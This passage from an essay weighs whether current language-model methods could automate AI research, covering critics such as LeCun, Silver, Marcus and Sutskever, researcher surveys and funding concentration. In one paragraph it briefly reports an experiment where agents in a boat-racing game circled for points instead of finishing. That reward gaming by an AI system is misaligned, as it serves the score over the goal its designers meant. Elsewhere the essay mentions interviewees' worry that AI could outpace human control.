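LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. According to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office. The evidence for the company's approach is still limited. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA in theory but found that current models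 remain brittle.

Other companies use the term "world model" for systems that predict what a viewer would see, an approach LeCun rejects. World Labs, founded by Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion this year and makes an interactive video generator of this kind, as does Google with Genie 3. Oliver Cameron, who runs a similar company, Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. To improve as language models did, they would need far more data, and first-person video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text.

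LeCun has not softened his view. Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* summarizes a talk he gave at a computer vision conference in September 2026 as saying that language and tokens alone will never enable AI to handle the physical world.

### Learning from experience

Silver mainly objects to language models getting their knowledge from human data. In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he compares this data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut", and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. A model trained to imitate people picks up their mistakes along with their knowledge. If it learned only from European astronomy written before Copernicus, it would put the Earth at the center of the universe. More text from the same period wouldn't correct it, but observing the planets might.

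Silver and Sutton described their alternative in an April 2025 paper about what they call the "Era of Experience". In The Decoder's summary, AI agents would learn continuously from their own experience instead of human knowledge, and use world models to predict the consequences of their actions.

Their model case is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, was trained on games between people (MIT Technology Review, *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own*, 2019), but AlphaZero started with only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each legal move is and who is likely to win. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore the most promising sequences of moves, and usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone.

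The program plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network so that its move ratings better match the search's choices and its forecasts of the winner better match the results. If the network gave one side an 80% chance of winning and that side lost, training lowers its forecast for similar positions. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats over millions of games. AlphaZero beat specialised programs at several games, including Stockfish at chess, without studying any human games.

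Each version of AlphaZero's network helped train a better one, but the learning procedure stayed as people had designed it, so the gains did not compound.

Chess also has exact rules, a clear winner and games that a computer can play in seconds. Outside games, somebody has to build the environment and define success, and small errors in the definition can have odd results. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents trained on a boat-racing game drove in circles because that scored more points than finishing the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, says pretrained language models are less exposed to this problem because they start with a rough average of human values.

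Starting from nothing is also slow. Human text contains the results of experiments that took centuries, and a system trained without it would have to repeat many of them. It could do so quickly in a simulation, but only if someone already knew enough to build an accurate one.

Silver accepts these drawbacks. His company in London, Ineffable Intelligence, is building what its investors at Sequoia Capital call a "superlearner". According to Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, it will have no pretraining and won't imitate anyone. It is supposed to discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic motor skills to major intellectual breakthroughs, "in a world built to teach it", though Huang and Lin don't explain how to build that world.

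Ineffable has plenty of money and compute to try its approach. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. By September it had hired six senior people with the title of cofounder, four of them former colleagues of Silver's at DeepMind. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its agreement with Google Cloud to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. The company has no product so far, and the main evidence for its approach is still the success of AlphaZero and similar systems at games.

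### Symbols and programs

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argues in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) that the scaling laws measure how well a model predicts text, which isn't the deep comprehension that true AI would need. He also argues that these laws are regularities that might stop holding. He says that letting models reason for longer works best in mathematics and coding, because developers can generate large amounts of verified data there, and he expected it to work poorly on open-ended problems.

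Marcus wrote this in February 2025, and his examples of errors come from models now several generations old. His central claim was only that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. As he recognised, the companies were already moving from pure scaling to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the mainstream approach could succeed even if he was right. He ends by calling for "genuinely new ideas" without proposing any. Elsewhere he has long favoured neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs.

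The purely symbolic systems of the 1970s show why he wants a combination. To build a tool for diagnosing bacterial infections, researchers asked doctors how they reached their conclusions and turned their answers into hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow the program's reasoning, but it missed whatever the doctors couldn't put into words.

In program synthesis, the computer searches for a program that reproduces a few examples and then applies it to new cases, so people don't have to write the rules by hand. Suppose the examples show 1 becoming 3, 2 becoming 5 and 3 becoming 7. A search over simple operations soon finds "double the number, then add one", which turns 10 into 21. The computer has learned an exact rule from three examples, and a person can read it. Chollet's ARC puzzles, a well-known test of reasoning, have the same form, with patterns of colored squares instead of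 numbers.

Program search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length. With 20 available operations, there are about 3 million programs of five steps and about 10 trillion of ten steps. LeCun says Allen Newell and Herbert Simon ran into this problem in the 1950s with their General Problem Solver program, because most interesting problems have far too many possible solutions to check. A neural network can reduce the search by selecting promising operations at each step. If it selects three each time, only about 59,000 ten-step programs remain, although the search fails if the network ever excludes the right operation. Chollet co-founded a company, Ndea, in early 2025 to develop this combination of neural networks and program search.

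Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Unreasonable Labs, focuses on scientific discovery. He told Transformer that a language model is like a net, which more data and parameters make denser without ever closing all the small holes. He thinks human minds keep revising a graph of concepts, including the concepts themselves, and that this is how people arrived at ideas such as numbers and entropy. A language model can recombine what it has stored, but its parameters are fixed once training ends. He proposes connecting it to a symbolic procedure that can manipulate and extend a structured set of concepts afterwards.

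Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million in March 2026, about 1% of what AMI or Ineffable raised. In an early demonstration, an engineer asked its system to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light. The company says the system produced a successful design, a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Journalists at Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and it produced something similar. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades. The demonstration therefore gives no reason to think that the symbolic part of the system contributed an idea that a language model would have missed.

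Neurosymbolic AI is also the hardest of the proposals to separate from the mainstream approach. A coding agent that writes a program, runs it and reads the result already combines a neural network with explicit symbols. Neurosymbolic and mainstream researchers disagree about whether the symbols should be a tool the model uses or part of how it thinks.

### An age of research

Sutskever helped start the trend toward larger neural networks, which he now wants to move beyond. He co-created AlexNet, an image recognition network whose success in 2012 showed what large neural networks could do. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Because systems are already so big, he says, "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers".

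The scaling laws help explain his point. Spending more on a known method brings fairly predictable improvement, but each further step costs a multiple of the last. This is much harder to afford when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars than when it costs thousands. At some point, developing a new idea becomes cheaper than scaling up the existing method.

Sutskever made the remark in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and singled out generalisation as the main weakness. He argued that models learn from far more examples than people do, yet are much worse at applying what they have learned to new situations. He declined to describe the principle he hoped would fix this. Safe Superintelligence, the company he co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, more than AMI and Ineffable combined.

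Outsiders can't test his proposal as they can test JEPA, because he hasn't published a method. His view is informative because few people have seen more of scaling from the inside, but it is a judgment about where progress will come from and doesn't show that scaling has stopped working. Companies committed to scaling are also hedging. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, who co-authored the paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures.

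### The shared complaints and the replies to them

Four complaints about language models recur in these arguments, though not every critic makes all of them.

The most straightforward argument is that language models don't learn after deployment. A new employee gets better at a job over several months, while a model's parameters stay fixed. Defenders reply that saved notes and training the next model can carry the experience forward. This reply is fairly strong for AI research, where most work leaves a written record that a successor can learn from, but weaker for skills that people find hard to write down. LeCun's and Silver's best-known systems haven't solved the problem either. V-JEPA 2's parameters stayed fixed while it controlled robots, and AlphaZero's network doesn't change after training.

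Critics also say that neural networks need far too many examples, a problem called poor sample efficiency. A teenager in Florida can get a driver's license after 50 hours of supervised practice, or about 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has driven more than 200 million miles, over 130,000 times as far, plus billions more in simulation. Waymo's system isn't a language model, but LeCun makes a similar argument about language models. In July 2026, he said that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

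The best reply is that the comparison ignores the teenager's head start, which is at least 15 years of looking at the world with a brain that evolution shaped for it. Pretraining gives a language model a similar head start, and the model can then often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt. V-JEPA 2 likewise trained on a million hours of other video before its 62 hours of robot video. Marblestone suggests that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world.

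Needing many examples also matters less for machines than for people, because a company can train one model and copy it. But copying helps only where there are enough examples to train the first model. Companies carry out very few training runs at the largest scale, so a system that needed thousands of examples could not learn from those runs how to design the next one.

A deeper complaint is that language models learn which words go together rather than what causes what. Transformer describes two experiments, one that is evidence against this complaint and one that supports it. In 2022, researchers trained a small relative of GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. They found that the network's internal activity represented the board, and that the network used this representation to choose its moves. Next-token prediction had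 produced a simple world model, because keeping track of the pieces is a good way to predict which moves can follow.

In a later study, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The models predicted the next turn almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal representations was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible connections. Such a model can give good directions on familiar routes but fail when a street is closed.

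The two experiments are compatible. Predicting the next token can produce an accurate world model, as it did with Othello, but the New York experiment shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee one. A mistake about any of an Othello board's 64 squares soon leads to a wrong prediction, whereas a city has thousands of junctions, and a model can do well on ordinary journeys without getting the rest of the map right. A high score on familiar tasks is therefore poor evidence of a sound causal model, whether the system learned from text or from video. Reinforcement learning may help, since a model that runs code or experiments gets feedback from its own actions, and most causes that matter in AI research are inside a computer.

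Cao's complaint that language models can't have truly new ideas matters most for an intelligence explosion. His argument from fixed parameters is not convincing by itself. The rules of chess are fixed too, yet they allow more games than anyone could ever play, and a model with fixed parameters can write down a new concept and build on it later in the same task. AlphaZero found strategies that it had not learned from people, and language models have since contributed to proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. A narrower complaint remains, because mathematicians had already stated those problems and a proof is either right or wrong. There is no such test for whether a new concept is useful or a question is worth asking, so training by trial and error helps less with inventing them.

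### What the critics disagree about

The critics agree that the mainstream approach is missing something, but they disagree about what. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence found that many other AI researchers share their doubts.

Silver wants to stop learning from human data, while Cao wants to keep the language model and add to it. Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* warns against building human ideas about thinking into a machine, and a graph of concepts modelled on the human mind comes close to doing that. LeCun wants to search for solutions in a continuous space of representations, whereas program synthesis searches through discrete symbols. V-JEPA 2 learned its world model without rewards, which are the basis of Silver's method. When Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, LeCun publicly mocked him.

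Silver and Sutton also want world models, and LeCun's plans also include agents that act and learn from the consequences. But the researchers differ on how the work should proceed. LeCun dismisses the idea that a small team working in secret could reach AGI within a few years, because he thinks so hard a problem needs the whole scientific community, while Sutskever has kept his ideas to himself.

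This disagreement weakens the case for any particular alternative more than it weakens the case against language models. The critics can all be right that general intelligence needs a different approach, but they can't cite one another as support for their own alternatives, and each has to explain why the problems the others point to are less important. Commercial incentives are at least as much of a concern here as at the leading companies. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted in March that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money.

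The critics don't rule out an intelligence explosion either. According to Kahn, the new generation of AI companies that includes Ineffable and Safe Superintelligence has the stated mission of creating superintelligence. Silver describes his own mission as "making first contact with superintelligence", and says that a system which learns for itself could go on learning without limit. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), from DeepMind, which uses the mainstream approach, lists new paradigms as a route from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, better coordination between agents and recursive self-improvement. Whether the need for a new paradigm would delay an explosion depends partly on whether people or AI systems discover it.

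LeCun comes closest to denying an intelligence explosion, though he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, after "a few conceptual breakthroughs". Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he told Fortune in October he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He expects a slower transition because he thinks AI will remain a tool for scientists for a long time, like a staff of diligent research assistants who may be cleverer than their boss but still work on what the boss chooses. This claim about who will direct research could be wrong even if he is right about language models.

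## The claim that AI research has no single orthodoxy

Critics of language models disagree about what should replace them, and many researchers at the leading companies see no need to replace them. This range of opinion suggests that AI research has no orthodoxy, meaning a view or method that the field treats as settled. If so, it could be a mistake to ask whether "the mainstream approach" leads to an intelligence explosion.

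The word "orthodoxy" can refer to what researchers believe, the methods they use, or where money and computing power go. Researchers can disagree about many questions even when the field's richest companies all invest in the same approach.

### What researchers believe

The most widely quoted evidence comes from a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For the report, AAAI (2025) brought together 24 experienced researchers and surveyed its wider community, receiving 475 responses. About two thirds of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

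In an AAAI survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. Fortune (2025) contrasted this result with Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's predictions that AGI was close, and concluded that most academics in the field appeared to agree with Yann LeCun.

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, so the 76% may describe far fewer than the 475 people who took part, although TechSpot reported it as a share of all of them. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% those on public perceptions of AI, and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a percentage of roughly 150 to 260 people, who may have picked the topic because they had strong views on it.

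The question's wording is also ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" could mean only bigger models and more data, which is how TechSpot paraphrased it, or it could include reinforcement learning and tools. AAAI carried out the study between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when companies had only recently begun training models to reason at length. A respondent could have regarded that training as a new approach or as part of the current one. Because the question was about AGI, the answers don't measure doubts about automated AI research, which might not require AGI.

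Answers to other questions suggest what the doubters thought was missing. Of those who answered questions about reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would need to be symbolic. Of those who answered questions about embodiment, or having a physical body, 75% agreed that it is important for the future of AI research. People who work on symbolic methods or robots were probably more likely to choose these topics, so both figures may overstate support across the field.

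Interviews can bring out reasons that a survey misses. For their 2025 interview study, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The participants had therefore probably thought about the subject more than most of their peers. One PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

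Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Many of them worried that it would make every other risk worse, or that AI would develop faster than people could understand and control it.

They disagreed about how hard it would be to get there. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through small improvements. Academics more often named fundamental obstacles and were more sceptical of explosive growth. One PhD student argued that language models could not produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea in advance. But one professor expected computers to search through the many choices involved in training a model, and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

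The interviewees offered several explanations for the gap. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that their colleagues remember decades of broken promises about AI. One said that anyone who brings up an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said that their leaders encourage such discussions and that they had seen earlier doubts about rapid progress proved wrong. People who believe in an intelligence explosion also tend to leave universities for the companies, and the companies have to impress investors.

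These pressures could produce a gap between the two groups even if both had seen the same evidence. The groups are also small, with seven current company researchers and nine academics. One author worked out the themes alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the transcripts by position for the main comparisons.

The largest survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at one of six leading venues. Of these, 299 were asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including in AI, and this could make progress more than ten times faster within five years.

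Neither belief nor disbelief in an intelligence explosion was an orthodoxy among the researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts. 9% thought the argument for one "quite likely" to be broadly correct and 20% thought it "likely". Another 24% gave it about an even chance, 24% considered it unlikely and 23% quite unlikely.

The median answer, about an even chance, had not changed since AI Impacts first asked in 2016, but expectations about timing had. In 2022, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047. The new systems apparently changed researchers' minds about when such machines would arrive, but not about what would happen next. Many expected a dramatic worldwide acceleration in technology but doubted that it would come quickly. The median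 respondent saw a 20% chance of it within two years of the machines' arrival and an 80% chance within 30 years.

Grace and colleagues also asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if various inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that halving research effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. This counts against the case for a software-driven explosion, because an automated workforce would mainly supply research effort and algorithms. However, the differences between the inputs were modest, and so many respondents answered 0% or 100% that some had probably misunderstood the question.

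Small changes in wording can have large effects on forecasts. Half the respondents had to name the year by which a milestone had even odds of being reached, and their answers implied that machines would outperform people at every task in 17 years. The other half had to give the probability for particular years, and their answers implied 34 years. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events sound almost identical. Only 15% of the people contacted took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field, and that experts have no track record of predicting AGI.

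Researchers may also be unaware of how much they differ. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the arrival of these machines, only 10% answered "a lot", yet individual forecasts varied greatly. A researcher who talks mainly to like-minded colleagues can easily mistake the group's opinion for the field's.

That may explain why outsiders describe the field so differently. Naam (2026), *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is a sceptic's essay on the blog Noahpinion. Its introduction calls belief in a fast takeoff widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people who work on AI safety. That description fits the company researchers Field and colleagues interviewed better than it fits the 299 people in the AI Impacts survey.

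More recent evidence covers narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* presents forecasts made in November and December 2025 by a panel that included experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The institute chose the questions to shed light on an AI-driven explosion, but its published highlights cover things that might accompany one, such as coding scores, hiring and data centers. Experts and superforecasters usually gave similar numbers, but their written reasons showed deep disagreements. For example, some attributed the rush to build data centers to a financial bubble and others to the value of AI agents.

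In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In the 2023 survey, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 38% said faster progress would. The two questions differ too much to measure a trend. Researchers could also support a slowdown without believing that an intelligence explosion is likely, because even a small chance of disaster could justify slowing down.

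Some well-known forecasters have shortened their timelines further. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes several people who did so after the research group METR published a report on AI research that month. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for instance, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also devotes a section to the many people who remain sceptical. The shorter timelines are the views of a few people who follow the subject closely, but they are a reason not to treat surveys from 2023 or 2025 as a guide to opinion today.

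The main results are compatible, though they look contradictory. Most of AAAI's respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI, most of Field and colleagues' interviewees considered automated AI research one of the gravest risks, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 were divided over an intelligence explosion. Different people gave these answers at different times, and even one person could consistently give all three.

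Suppose a researcher thinks present methods have a 20% chance of producing systems able to do nearly all AI research, and that if they do, there is a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion. If she also thinks AGI is at least as hard as automating research, she would tell AAAI that scaling is unlikely to yield AGI. She would tell AI Impacts that the explosion argument has about an even chance of being correct, because that argument starts from the assumption that AI already does the research. Her overall probability of an explosion from present methods would be 10%. At that probability, she would be a sceptic but could still call automated research one of the most serious risks from AI.

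### Which methods they use

The field as a whole has always used many methods, and AAAI's report devotes one of its 17 chapters to the diversity of research approaches. The word "AI" hides much of that diversity. Another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, led by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, repeats a comparison by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who imagine a language in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, rockets and container ships. Almost any statement about "vehicles" would be true of only a few of them.

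Many AI researchers still improve programs that check computer chips for errors or schedule deliveries, and most of them would never describe their work as a route to AGI. Their work shows that AI has no single method, but a forecast about language models doesn't depend on these other kinds of AI.

A better argument for plurality is that the dominant method has changed before. *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (Jensen, Danks and colleagues, 2025), written for the Computing Research Association's Computing Community Consortium, lists three earlier paradigms since the field began in 1956: symbolic processing, knowledge-based systems, which stored expert knowledge as rules, and statistical machine learning. People hailed each as the start of a new age, and each had important uses before giving way to something that built on it. Deep neural networks have been dominant for less than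 15 years, and Jensen and colleagues consider another shift "virtually inevitable", though they don't know when it will come or what it will be.

They also explain why a paradigm usually looks permanent while it lasts. The people who popularise it emphasise its strengths, and its limits become clear only later. Most researchers are busy using it, so few look for a successor, and the right successor is often obvious only in hindsight.

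Three earlier replacements are a small sample, and they are much stronger evidence that neural networks will eventually be replaced than they are for any particular date. Rich Sutton read the same history differently, as a repeated victory for general methods that use more computation. In his view, neural networks succeed for the same reason that earlier winning programs did.

Jensen and colleagues propose six possible successors, which they chose after discussions with AI experts in early 2025:

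- Neurosymbolic AI, which Gary Marcus and others favour.
- Neuromorphic AI, which runs on chips that imitate neurons and is meant to use much less power.
- Embodied AI, which learns by acting in the physical world or a realistic simulation.
- Multi-agent AI, in which specialised agents share work, negotiate and check one another.
- Human-centered AI, which is designed from the start to work with people and understand social situations.
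- Quantum AI, which would use quantum computers for tasks such as search and physical simulation.

Each candidate had to be possible, though not necessarily likely, and had to include a method as well as a goal. The list therefore shows that researchers can describe alternatives, but it provides little evidence about how likely those alternatives are. Jensen and colleagues call quantum AI "still somewhat speculative" and report that neuromorphic chips can give different results from one run to the next.

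The six are also less like rivals than they appear. Neuromorphic and quantum AI mainly change the hardware, human-centered AI mainly changes what a system is for, and multi-agent AI changes how systems divide up work. Several could be combined with a language model, and multi-agent AI already has been. Jensen and colleagues' sources on it include Anthropic's account of a research system made of several language model agents. Embodied and neurosymbolic AI are more direct challenges, because their supporters think that language models learn from the wrong material or represent it in the wrong way. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus reject the view that scaling is all you need, but they acknowledge many ways to build a neurosymbolic alternative.

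### Whether frontier systems are still one approach

The leading companies have adopted so many techniques that "the mainstream approach" may no longer refer to one thing. Jensen and colleagues describe modern systems as ecosystems that connect a large neural network to outside memory, sources of knowledge, further training and smaller specialised models. They add that many of the techniques now used to make neural networks more efficient were developed for AI systems of earlier paradigms.

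In mathematics, for example, a language model can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker, an ordinary program that follows fixed logical rules, accepts the proof only if every step is valid. The checker can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Supporters of symbolic AI can fairly point out that the guarantee of correctness comes entirely from the checker, which is the symbolic part, and supporters of language models can reply that the language model comes up with the proof.

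This makes AAAI's question about the share of symbolic techniques hard to answer. The neural network does almost all the computation in such a system, but without the checker, a mathematician would have to read a long proof before anyone could trust it. A respondent could call the same design 5% or 50% symbolic, depending on whether they considered the amount of computation or the importance of the checker.

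Jensen and colleagues count a proposed future as a unified paradigm if some research projects fit it and others do not. The mainstream approach passes this test. A model that combines transformer layers with a different architecture fits, as does a team of language model agents that uses a proof checker. David Silver's plan doesn't fit because it leaves out pretraining, and LeCun's V-JEPA 2 doesn't fit because it has no language model at its center.

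Another way to find which part a mixed system depends on most is to remove its parts one at a time. Without the proof checker, the system described above would still write proofs, though with more mistakes. Without reinforcement learning, it would be much worse at long problems but could still attempt them. Without the pretrained network, the remaining parts would have nothing to check, search or reward. By this measure, the leading systems have varied parts but still depend on one kind of network.

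Some authors define the mainstream more narrowly. *Position* (2026), which defends systems of agents as a route to AGI, presents them as an alternative to scaling a single large model, while accepting that scaling is effective. The definition used here includes agents with tools in the mainstream approach. Two people who agree about which system will succeed can therefore disagree about whether its success would vindicate the mainstream.

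A loose definition also makes the forecast harder to test. If the companies adopt every successful idea, whoever thought of it, then "present methods will automate AI research" means only that something the companies do will work. The forecast is easier to test if "present methods" means a pretrained language model, improved by reinforcement learning and run as an agent with tools. It would then be false if the first system to automate AI research learned mainly from its own experience or planned with a world model trained on video, even if OpenAI or Anthropic had built it.

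### Where the money and computing power go

Research on many methods continues, but evidence suggests that it has become more concentrated. AAAI's report describes efforts to make large language models more factual as arguably the largest area of AI research today, and formal reasoning with guaranteed correctness as "considerably less in vogue". The growing need for expensive hardware has drawn researchers from universities to companies, and universities don't build the leading models.

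Scientific American reports that many researchers welcome neurosymbolic AI as an escape from an "unhealthy monopoly of neural networks" in AI research. About a third of respondents to AAAI's survey answered its questions on public perceptions. Of those, 74% thought that hype was driving the direction of research, and 87% wanted the community to teach the public, journalists and investors about the diversity of AI techniques. People annoyed by hype were probably more likely to answer these questions. The figures show discontent but are only indirect evidence that research has narrowed.

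Concern about the narrowing of AI research predates the present boom. An essay on the subject in OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* still uses GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, as its example of a powerful language model. The essay examines how private companies have narrowed the field further and suggests ways for governments to encourage more variety. Its examples of progress include game playing, speech recognition, language and protein structure. All of them relied on deep learning, and large technology companies were responsible for most of them.

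Companies have good reasons to make similar choices. According to Jensen and colleagues, virtually all of them have staked their future on neural networks and language models, and they build on the same published research and computing technology. Their products therefore differ little, so each company has to move quickly. A known method brings a usable improvement within months, while a new paradigm may take a decade and might never work. Jensen and colleagues think universities with government funding are better placed to take such risks. They have an interest in that conclusion, since most of them work at universities and the National Science Foundation supported their project. But neural networks did develop through decades of academic research before companies adopted them.

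Companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power between methods, but investment in the alternatives gives a rough idea. LeCun's AMI Labs, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence together raised a little over $5 billion in the rounds described earlier. Fortune wrote in March 2025 of "hundreds of billions of dollars" going into computing hardware and energy for the mainstream companies' plans. If that meant only $200 billion, the three challengers would have less than 3% as much. The comparison is crude, because a lot of the hardware serves customers and the large companies also fund some research on other methods. But even if it were off by a factor of five, the mainstream approach would still have far more funding.

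A company can spend most of its money on a method it considers incomplete, because the method sells and may form part of whatever comes next. Fortune (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis thinks AGI still requires the ability to learn continuously and from only a few examples, better long-term memory, and improved reasoning and planning. His company is nevertheless one of the leading builders of language models.

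AI research therefore has a strong orthodoxy in funding, a weaker one in practice, and none about where the methods will lead. LeCun's complaint about what Fortune calls the industry's "singular focus" on language models is consistent with a survey finding that most of his colleagues share his doubts.

### Two readings of the same curves

Part of the disagreement is about what an approach's success shows. In the philosophy of science, realists hold that a theory works well because it has captured something true about the world. Pluralists hold that several approaches can each capture part of the truth, and that a field learns more by pursuing several at once. People interpret the scaling laws in both ways.

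Altman is optimistic. In a 2025 essay that Jensen and colleagues quote, he wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that spending more brings "continuous and predictable gains". Jensen and colleagues describe diminishing returns relative to cost, limited supplies of good data, and growing energy use.

These are descriptions of the same curve. The gains are as predictable as Altman claims, and each costs a multiple of the one before.

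A realist would say that such a regular pattern is unlikely to be an accident. It suggests that the method has found something general about learning, and that abilities which are still weak will improve as models grow. V-JEPA 2, a very different kind of model, also improved with size and data, which supports this reading.

A pluralist would reply, much as Marcus does, that the curve shows how well one family of models does on one measure. Error in predicting text falls smoothly because developers train the models to reduce it. It doesn't follow that planning, causal understanding and research judgment lie on the same curve, or that extending it can produce every kind of intelligence. The exponent also varies with the data and the experimental setting, which would be surprising if the curve described a general law of intelligence.

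The obvious way to settle this is to give the rival methods as much computing power as language models and compare the results, but the orthodoxy in funding makes this difficult. Comparing them in small experiments can be misleading. Suppose a language model's error is C^−0.05, where C is the amount of compute relative to a small experiment, and a rival method's error is 2 × C^−0.1. The rival has twice the error in the small experiment, but its error falls faster as compute increases. The two errors are equal when C^0.05 is 2, so C is 2^20, or about a million times the compute of the small experiment. The rival is better above that amount, but anyone who compared the methods only in the small experiment would reject it.

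A realist can answer this example well by pointing out that researchers can compare how fast the two methods improve as well as how good they are. Ten times the compute would reduce the language model's error by 11% and its rival's by 21%, and two cheap experiments would reveal the difference. The companies would profit enormously from a method that improves faster, so they have a strong reason to run such experiments. They still build language models, which suggests that they haven't found such a method.

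But this works only if the methods share a measure and follow a steady curve from the beginning. LeCun's systems predict representations, so their error isn't directly comparable to a language model's error at predicting text. Silver's proposal depends on a rich environment that doesn't exist yet. Some abilities also appear only above a certain size, and language models might have looked unpromising to anyone judging them by small versions. The realist reading is therefore stronger for variations on present systems, which companies can test cheaply, than for methods that would need a different kind of data or a different measure of success.

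Neither reading implies a view about an intelligence explosion, since a realist can expect chip supply to limit progress and a pluralist can expect language models to help find their successors.

### What the disagreement means for the forecast

A forecast about the best-funded method can be correct even if most researchers reject it. Whether language models can automate AI research depends on what the models do when companies train them with enormous resources. Companies can run that experiment without the agreement of the wider field, including the 76% in AAAI's survey who expressed doubt. Neural networks were once one of several competing approaches, and Jensen and colleagues stress that hardly anyone foresaw how successful the networks would be.

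That history can also support the opposite conclusion. The method that eventually prevailed came from outside the dominant paradigm of its time, so concentrated funding does not prove that the funders have chosen well. Funding lets researchers test a method thoroughly, which makes success more likely if the method can work at all. It also makes the method look better than rivals that have never been tested as thoroughly.

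The disagreement among researchers is still evidence, because they know the technology well and the public case for an explosion has not persuaded most of them. Someone who assigned a 95% probability to an explosion from present methods would need to explain why so many specialists are unconvinced. Possible explanations are that only the companies have the relevant information, or that academics are reluctant to speculate. But surveys of AI researchers are weak evidence of what will happen, because their answers change so much with the wording. The surveys are better evidence against the claim that the field has reached a conclusion in either direction.

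Diversity of methods also matters for a more practical reason. If language models stopped improving before they could automate research, a field with many active alternatives would have other methods to pursue. Concentrated funding makes this harder. Because the leading companies depend on the same kind of model, they would probably reach the same limit at about the same time, and the alternatives would have had little testing at large scale.

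## The case that AI will improve itself without an explosion

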